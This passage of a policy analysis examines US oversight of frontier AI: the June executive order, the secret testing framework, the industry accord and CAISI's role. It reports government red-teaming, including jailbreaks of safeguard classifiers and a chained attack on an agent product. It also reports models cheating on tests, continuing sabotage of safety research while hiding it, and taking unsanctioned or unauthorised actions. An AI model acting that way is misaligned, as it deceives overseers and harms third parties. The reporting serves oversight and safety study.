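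The main purpose of this sequence is to give defenders a head start. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If a model can find security flaws in a hospital's network, the hospital would benefit from using it before criminals can.

A head start could do good even if no one can stop a launch. In the release example, the public would have accepted an added risk below 0.4%. If early access for hospitals and utilities cut the risk from 1% to 0.3%, launching would be the right choice for the public too. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether the risk has fallen that far.

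The order has other limits:

- "Up to 30 days" is a maximum. A developer that offered three days would be within it.
- The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.
- The government gets access, but the order does not require it to write a report, make a recommendation or reach a view before the 30 days end.

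If officials found the problem in the release example on the twentieth day, they could ask the company to wait for the fix, but the order would give them no power to make it wait.

Section 3(c) reassured the industry by providing that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 to require a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing. Section 5 leaves untouched any powers that agencies already have by law, and Congress could pass a licensing law at any time.

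Companies get more specific protection than the public does. The government's access is subject to appropriate rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but no provision covers telling the public that a model has passed the threshold. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned that developers might therefore learn little about how the government had judged their models. It added that officials have no deadline for responding and that a company would have limited ability to challenge a designation.

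Wilson Sonsini noted that the order does not explain how the government might obtain a model whose developer declines to take part. The firm added that the president can still demand information from companies on commercial capabilities that affect national security. The Biden administration did this with AI developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence.

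### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The order puts the director of the NSA in charge of the central decision but doesn't make clear what that decision covers. The agencies are to build the benchmark and "determine the threshold" for a covered frontier model, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. That could mean choosing the threshold, deciding whether a particular model passes it, or both.

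The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as having the director both write the standard and rule on each model. It objects that nobody outside would then have the role or the expertise to catch a mistake. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others at the Defense Department, but the order gives none of them a veto. The Commerce Department is not on that list and takes part only through NIST's director, whom the other agencies consult on the scheme's design. The order never mentions CAISI, although the commerce secretary had made it the industry's "primary point of contact" for testing.

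The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already work for the agencies involved and have secure facilities. Because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but considers this manageable.

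The criticism is sound, but it matters more if the NSA sets the threshold too high than if it sets it too low. If the threshold is too low, a developer will notice that its fairly ordinary model has been designated a covered frontier model, and it can complain or stay out. An outside assessor would be most useful when the threshold is too high, because a dangerous model then goes through without the designation and its developer has no reason to object.

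The NSA may also have mixed motives, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful for spying as well as for defending networks. That is a reason to want a second opinion, but not evidence that the NSA would misuse its position. A good argument for choosing the NSA is that few other agencies can judge how dangerous a hacking tool is.

The federation also objects to the order's lack of criteria for choosing trusted partners, which means nobody can judge whether a company that gets early access deserved it. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, expected the choice to affect competition, because some companies would get the most capable models before others. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does.

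### The May draft

Trump was due to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony on the 21st. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the abandoned draft would have required a 90-day review before release, given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, and imposed stronger reporting requirements on companies developing powerful models. AI companies objected that compulsory testing would slow them down while Chinese rivals faced nothing similar, and the article calls their objections decisive.

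Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the postponed draft as "nearly identical" to the order that Trump signed. The two descriptions cannot both be right about the same text. Wilson Sonsini writes that the window was reportedly 90 days in "earlier drafts", in the plural, which may explain the discrepancy. Officials could have shortened it before the planned ceremony, in which case Trump shelved an order much like the one he signed 12 days later. The longer window therefore has better support than the claim that the review was compulsory.

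The length of the window also mattered. In the release example, the company needed two months to fix the flaw. If testers found it in the first month, the company could finish the fix within a 90-day window but not within a 30-day one.

If The Next Web is right, the companies got a requirement made voluntary. That would partly meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because it would show that policy moved towards the industry's position after the industry pressed for it. Proving capture would also require showing that the public interest called for the longer review. The administration said it worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", and that worry may have been sincere.

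### The framework nobody outside could read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that they met the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, although a source told her that only a handful of companies were in the room when the framework was discussed.

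Her article, which draws on unnamed sources and other press reports, gives these details:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. One of her sources said that officials had not clearly defined how capable or how risky a model must be.
- Developers should submit a model that is as close to launch-ready as possible, not an early version from partway through training.
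- A mix of administration officials conducts the review, instead of one agency.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's own employees have limited access.

If these reports are accurate, the framework is better on access than the order. Officials can learn much more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model. Limiting employees' access would also address harm from models that a company is already using internally, a risk that release rules usually don't cover. Nolan noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had played a part in recent hacks. But the limit would last 30 days at most and would begin only when the company submitted the model, which its staff might already have used for months.

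The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is odd because developers cannot recall these models. The framework would also exclude the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Companies trying to catch up with the leaders might welcome fewer hurdles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

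The framework was still secret weeks later. On 9 September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was calling for the framework's publication, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A day later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House had not released it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had filed a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit, and the government gave it 132 pages of records. On 15 September, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) said these records revealed the framework only "very partly". That article is the latest firm evidence that the text remained secret. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking for public criteria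 for trusted partners.

There are sensible reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hostile governments could learn which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. These reasons do not apply to the rules of procedure, because publishing who reviews a model and what happens if they find a problem would not help anyone break into a network.

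Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything under Biden. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Because the text isn't public, none of them can show whether the framework is too weak or too strong.

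### Could "voluntary" become binding?

Thierer's fear has some legal support. Ropes & Gray argued in its analysis of the June order that voluntary schemes tend to become "de facto standards of care" once most of an industry has joined. A standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. If a developer skipped a review that all its rivals accepted, and criminals then used its model to attack a bank, the bank's lawyers would cite the skipped review. Ropes & Gray also expected companies that stayed out to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations.

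Government purchasing could have a similar effect. CISA can issue binding directives to federal agencies, and Wilson Sonsini noted that these often end up in the contracts of companies that sell to the government. The firm also thought a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for export controls. A developer might therefore cooperate with a voluntary scheme to protect its government contracts or foreign sales.

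Both firms wrote before the framework existed, so these were forecasts. The argument about standards of care also has a weakness, because a court would struggle to hold a company to a classified benchmark and an unpublished procedure. It could more easily ask whether the company had offered its model for review at all.

Developers would therefore face pressure mostly to take part. A developer could submit every model, gain the legal and reputational benefits, and still launch over the testers' objections, so the government would get better access without much more influence. A written warning that later came out in court would be the exception. A company that had launched despite such a warning would be in a much worse position than one that had heard nothing. That risk might discourage companies from ignoring warnings, but it could also discourage them from asking for a review.

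### The accord

Officials and companies signed the accord nearly four months after the June order, and it takes a different approach. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, rather than machines that surpass humans. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", which also explains the names of the Super Intelligence Force and the renamed CAISI.

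Trump signed the document, and so did Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Later statements list SpaceX, xAI's parent company, where the September ones list xAI. The text takes up one page, followed by a page of signatures. It commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits":

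1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
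4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This goes further than the June order in some respects. It covers biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and it begins during training instead of shortly before release. The companies also promised to fix the problems they find, whereas the order contains no such promise.

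But the government has no part in any of the four layers. No agency gets access to a model, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Even an independent director willing to overrule the chief executive owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In the release example, a board committee that served shareholders perfectly could approve the launch, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

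The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's policy is to run a two-hour test for dangerous hacking skills, and staff run it every time. An auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if two hours were too short to find anything. To judge whether the controls are good enough, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company. The accord does not supply one, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

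Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reported that no enforcement mechanism was announced, and Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. It may still have some legal weight. If a company publicly promised independent audits and never arranged them, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to charge it under existing law with deceiving its customers. But the charge would punish only the false statement, so it would not apply to a company that carried out a weak audit exactly as promised.

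The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Trump compared it to "a constitution", and his AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". The document says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which leaves the matter open, so parties can sign it and still disagree about whether rules should follow.

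### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. The Super Intelligence Force and the six companies agreed the first ones at a meeting on 3 December, which the force's three vice chairs and Kratsios attended. The White House published the results that evening. Stan lists the five commitments below, and the right-hand column shows what they leave unsettled.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
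|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop or delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as independent, what the auditor may examine and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls themselves must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Who decides whether the minimum is high enough |
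| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of directors to meet and check that the company is complying | What happens if the committee does not meet, or finds that the company has not complied |

The last commitment is the weakest. Each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Some news reports made it sound firmer. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American outlet Semafor, describes it as a promise to set up the committee by that date. It also says that the "critical areas" the new internal controls must monitor are not yet fully defined. The September text named several, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, but the companies can still argue about what else should be included.

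The order of the deadlines also limits what the first reviews can show. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The board committees should then meet by the deadline for the standards, when the auditors may have had only a few weeks to work. The committees will probably be able to confirm that a team and an auditor are in place, but not that the controls work.

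Even so, the dates are an improvement, because nobody could have shown that a company had broken an undated promise to hire an auditor. By February 2027, an outsider should be able to ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The roadmaps are even easier to check because the companies promised to announce them.

It is less clear what the force could do about a missed deadline. The accord gives it no power over the companies, and the dates were set by agreement. Its members have more influence through their other jobs. Ferguson is at the Federal Trade Commission, and Michael is at the Pentagon, an important potential customer for the developers. If either agency responded to a missed deadline, the accord would start to look less voluntary, though nothing in the published commitments obliges them to respond.

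### The documents compared

No single arrangement covers every major developer in the same way. Microsoft is not part of the accord. Meta signed it but was not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May. The June order is voluntary and open to any developer, although the framework reportedly applies only to closed models.

The accord and the government's two testing channels could still support one another. If CAISI or the NSA found a dangerous capability, the company's internal team and board committee would be committed to getting it fixed. But no published term requires the company to pass the government's findings to its auditor or its board, or to show the auditor's report to the government.

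The table compares the written terms of the arrangements. No arrangement states a consequence for ignoring a finding, so by the consequence test all of them are consultation as written. Companies may still treat the findings as binding.

| | Access | Consequence | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing agreements** | CAISI can test before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed and if necessary in classified settings. No announced minimum time | "Voluntary product improvements". No announced penalty for withholding a model or ignoring a finding | Officials from other agencies may take part. No announced duty to publish results |
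| **June order** | Up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before trusted partners get it, if the developer offers. Cyber capabilities only | No stated penalty for refusing. Section 3 authorises no mandatory licence | Classified benchmark. Developers and researchers see assessments "as appropriate". Framework still unpublished in mid-September 2026 |
| **Accord** | An external auditor whom the company hires. No access for the government | The company promises to fix problems. No enforcement mechanism | Reports go to a committee of the company's board. No stated duty to inform the government or the public |

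## What government testing found and what companies changed

Developers are not required to act on what CAISI tells them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted on government findings. They had worked with CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which also tests frontier models. The accounts of this work that each company published in September 2025 are the strongest evidence that developers and officials can make AI products safer by cooperating.

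### Flaws that companies fixed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the clearest case, which involved ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI studied the product before its launch in July 2025 and red-teamed it afterwards, attacking it to look for weaknesses. It found two previously unknown security flaws, which it first thought harmless because other protections kept them from being exploited. It then combined them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could access and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

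UK AISI spent longer testing the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy documents. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations for misuse, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could examine others separately. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and the two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing its software and to others by retraining its monitoring systems. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off many warnings while developing those techniques.

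Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask its Claude models and what the models answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company also gave the testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, let them watch the classifiers' scores in real time, and kept in daily contact during critical phases. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. Some were universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. One of these led Anthropic to fundamentally restructure its safeguards, because blocking only that technique would not have stopped similar ones. Anthropic was still working on its response to another at the time of publication.

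The testers found the flaws themselves, so they did not have to rely on the companies' descriptions of their own products. Their work supports CSET's argument that each side has something the other lacks, since a government team found serious flaws that OpenAI had missed.

However, the fixes seem to have cost the companies little. In the release example, a two-month delay cost the developer $400 million, or less than $7 million a day. OpenAI needed only one day for its fix, and ChatGPT Agent was already on the market, so the work did not delay its launch. Anthropic's redesign must have taken more work, but the company does not mention postponing a model for it. Both companies also had a commercial reason to act, because customers do not want an agent that a stranger can take over. We can conclude that the testers gave useful technical help, but not that a company would act on a finding if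 it had to give up a product launch to do so.

The companies also chose which cases to write about. Suppose testers report 100 problems to each of two developers, and 80 of them are cheap to fix. One developer fixes all 100, while the other fixes the 80 cheap ones and only five of the 20 expensive ones. If both write only about the problems they fixed, readers will learn of 100 fixes at one company and 85 at the other, but they won't be able to tell that the second company left 15 expensive problems unfixed.

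Other sources do little to correct for this. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI credited its work with "concrete security improvements" but sent readers to the companies' posts for the details. UK AISI did the same in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also drew mainly on those posts. Both governments therefore vouch for the general claim that security improved, but the information about how quickly the companies made repairs and how extensive the redesign was comes from the companies themselves.

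### How an evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation gives the company several chances to decide how much the result will matter. The details vary, but the published accounts suggest a sequence like this:

1. **The company offers access.** It decides which versions of the model to hand over and when. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI a version representative of the one it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests.
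2. **The testers measure what the model can do.** They set it fixed challenges, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and have specialists probe it more freely. If the launch version refuses a task, they can switch to the more compliant one.
3. **The testers attack the safeguards.** They look for ways to make the protected model do what it should refuse.
4. **The testers report what they found.** The company checks the findings and decides which to fix. If there is time, it sends back a new version and the testers try again.
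5. **The company decides whether to release the model.** At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company makes the decision.
6. **The company publishes a system card.** This is the safety report that accompanies a model, and it may include a summary of the outside tests.

The testers mostly control how they measure the model and attack its safeguards, though the attacks may use the company's material. The company has most of the control over everything else.

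According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the version it sent back had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

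The decision was not necessarily reckless. Other outside testers had also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the severe jailbreaks they had found and verified. But a regulator able to delay the launch could have asked for a working version and another few days. By the consequence test, UK AISI's role was consultation, because OpenAI alone decided whether its response to the problem UK AISI had found was good enough.

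### More than 40 evaluations, few published results

NIST's May 2026 announcement of CAISI's 40-plus evaluations does not list the models or the results, but some results are public. UK AISI's list of publications includes two pre-release evaluations it did with CAISI's predecessor in late 2024, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. OpenAI has also published summaries of CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability, a conclusion no American developer had reason to object to.

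The total shows that CAISI is busy and that developers keep giving it models. Readers could judge oversight much better if CAISI also published how many evaluations found a serious problem and how many of those problems the developer fixed before release. Publishing these numbers would reveal no attack techniques. Without them, readers can't tell whether 40 evaluations produced 20 serious warnings that companies heeded, 20 that they ignored, or none.

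When NIST announced the 2024 agreements, it said the institute planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". The institute could do this just by sending a list of suggestions, which is less than readers may expect from the word "evaluation".

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The findings in the table come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the company's next group of models. The most capable of these is GPT-5.6 Sol.

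| Test | Main finding | Change reported with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI: GPT-5.5, biology | No broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security over a version of GPT-5 trained not to refuse | None |
| CAISI: GPT-5.5, hacking | Better than earlier GPT models on set tasks. In probing by specialists, a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex | None |
| UK AISI: GPT-5.5, hacking | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts | None |
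| UK AISI: GPT-5.5, safeguards | A universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work | Several updates, with the final version unverified |
| UK AISI: GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking | Completed the same simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts | None |
| UK AISI: GPT-5.6 Sol, sabotage | No confirmed case of the model sabotaging AI safety research unprompted | None |

Most of these findings led to no reported change, which is not surprising. Companies use tests of what a model can do to decide how strong its safeguards should be, and OpenAI was already treating both models as "High" risk in hacking and biology, the second-highest level in its framework. CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 were also fairly reassuring, so they don't show how OpenAI would have responded to alarming ones.

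CAISI compared GPT-5.5 mainly with earlier models. This is a sensible way to spot a sudden jump in risk, but it doesn't show that the earlier risk was acceptable. Small increases from one model to the next could also add up to a large one. UK AISI went further and judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once inside.

OpenAI did not report how long CAISI had to test GPT-5.5, though it said that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, worked from 2 to 9 April. If CAISI had a similar eight days, it could have run prepared tests but might not have had time to find an attack as elaborate as the one it built against ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic concluded from its joint work that sustained collaboration uncovers more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations do.

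OpenAI did publish some unflattering results, which suggests it was not interested only in advertising. In one of UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, sabotage of safety research was already under way when the model took over. The model continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases it hid this from the user. The model also tried to cheat in 12% of samples from UK AISI's hacking tests. In one instance it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

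OpenAI could still influence how its testers described their work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The approved post did report that the model cheated so often that one of METR's main measurements was unreliable, but readers cannot know what METR would have written without the review. CAISI and UK AISI may have agreed to different terms.

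### Releases that the government held back

No developer is publicly known to have postponed a launch because CAISI found a specific flaw, but two events in June and July 2026 came close.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

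Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter quoted in Asokan's *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (2026), the commerce secretary credited Anthropic with steps taken "in close coordination with the US government".

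Anthropic changed its product and lost more than two weeks of sales over a finding it considered minor, arguing that several less capable models could produce the same results. This is much better evidence that findings have consequences for developers than a one-day repair is. But the finding came from Amazon, and the government's power came from export law, not from the testing agreements.

CAISI's role is less clear. It tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department took a harsher view of the old safeguards than its own testing centre did, although CAISI may have reached its view only after the ban. The case shows that officials could force a company to act, but not that they did so because of their testers' judgment.

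In the other event, the government intervened before the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) also attributed the staggered release to that request. About 20 partners had access, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI evaluated the model during this period, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, after the administration approved.

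Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. The government asked for a delay that the June order gave it no power to require, OpenAI agreed, and testers had time to work while most customers waited. This is the best case so far for cooperative oversight in AI, and such a delay would normally be strong evidence of oversight.

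The evidence is weaker here, for two reasons. Officials asked for the limited release before CAISI had finished its evaluation, so the delay was a response to what the model might be able to do, not to a flaw testers had found. Quartz also does not report what concerns the reviewers raised later or what OpenAI changed. The reviewers may have asked for an important safeguard or for extra paperwork.

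OpenAI also had an unusually good reason to agree, because it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. Anthropic's models were still under export controls when the preview began. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's account of persuasion backed by sanctions, and the request might not have worked at another time. Altman told employees that OpenAI did not consider a government-curated list of users sustainable in the long term, which suggests it did not mean to set a precedent.

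Anthropic's offers after its own case were more lasting, at least as written. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards. It also promised computing power for the testers' research and staff to work beside them. These promises improve access, but they let Anthropic decide which models qualify. The company also called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

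### What UK AISI has published

Outsiders can learn more about government testing from UK AISI, which regularly publishes results under its own name. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years and published a report on the trends it saw. That number of systems is not directly comparable to CAISI's 40 evaluations, because testers may evaluate the same system several times.

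One of its tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. These samples are small, but if the two models were equally capable, a gap at least this large in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. Results like these let the public track a risk across different developers' models better than any company's system card can.

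On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest simulated network. Both models broke in without help in every completed run. UK AISI disclosed that the conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given them extra initial access. It still thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate the models' hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework.

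OpenAI had reached the Critical rating by itself. It warned in August that its next model might be Critical, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had by then tightened its internal security and paused whatever work with the model did not meet the new rules. So a developer may act on an inconvenient finding without a government tester's backing, which is evidence against the most cynical view of the companies. But OpenAI also decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough for release. UK AISI publicly confirmed the rating three months later.

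UK AISI has also published results that were less favourable than a company's own account. In its system card, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more inclined to stay within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, more often than previous OpenAI models did. The two claims are based on different tests, so both could be true.

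This independence has not guaranteed UK AISI access. In the summer of 2026, it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during one of its tests, which covered seven models and 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 actions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that weeks later Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, before release.

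The timing does not prove that Anthropic was punishing the institute. The company had paused some outside hacking tests while it improved its security, and only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But similar restrictions had not stopped UK AISI from testing Mythos 5. The British government responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. Because the collaboration is voluntary, UK AISI could not insist on seeing the model.

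## Who the government's testers answer to and what they can do

CAISI, a small office inside NIST, could not have insisted on seeing Mythos 5.1 either, because it has no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a company. It could still do some of an overseer's work if its staff were free to reach their own conclusions and share them outside the government.

### An office without its own law

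CAISI has no founding statute. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, dates the institute's creation, as the US AI Safety Institute, to November 2023. President Biden had issued a broad executive order on AI the month before. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, but the institute survived.

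CAISI relies on NIST's general powers. These include publishing reference data and asking manufacturers to take part in voluntary product standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. A commerce secretary could probably reorganise or close it without asking Congress.

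A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a statute. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026. The director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council, so CAISI would at least get a hearing. The text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) also has large gaps:

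- The director would get no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority.
- Publishing an evaluation would be optional.
- Information from a company would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities.
- The whole section would expire five years after enactment.

The secrecy clause would give companies less reason to hide bad news, but the government could do less with what it learned. If the developer in the release example told CAISI that its own tests put the added risk at 1%, no agency could use that figure to order a delay. It is also unclear whether the clause covers results that CAISI's staff produce by testing a company's model. If it does, a developer could veto their publication.

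### Changes of name and mission

The centre has had three official names in three years, and officials or lawmakers have proposed two more.

| Date | Name | Status |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | Official |
| May 2025 | Center for AI Safety and Leadership | Planned, never adopted |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Official |
| June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Proposed in H.R. 9363 |
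| By October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Official |

The new name reported in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) would have kept the word "safety". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, dropped the word when he announced CAISI on 3 June 2025 (the date is from MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, judged that the centre's main role was largely unchanged.

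The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* confirms that the latest name only reflects Trump's order on terminology. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

That mission is awkward for an overseer. CAISI is to test models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but it also serves as the industry's main contact in government. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". So the same office looks for dangers in American models and argues against some of the rules other countries might adopt in response. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic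 growth.

### Money and staff

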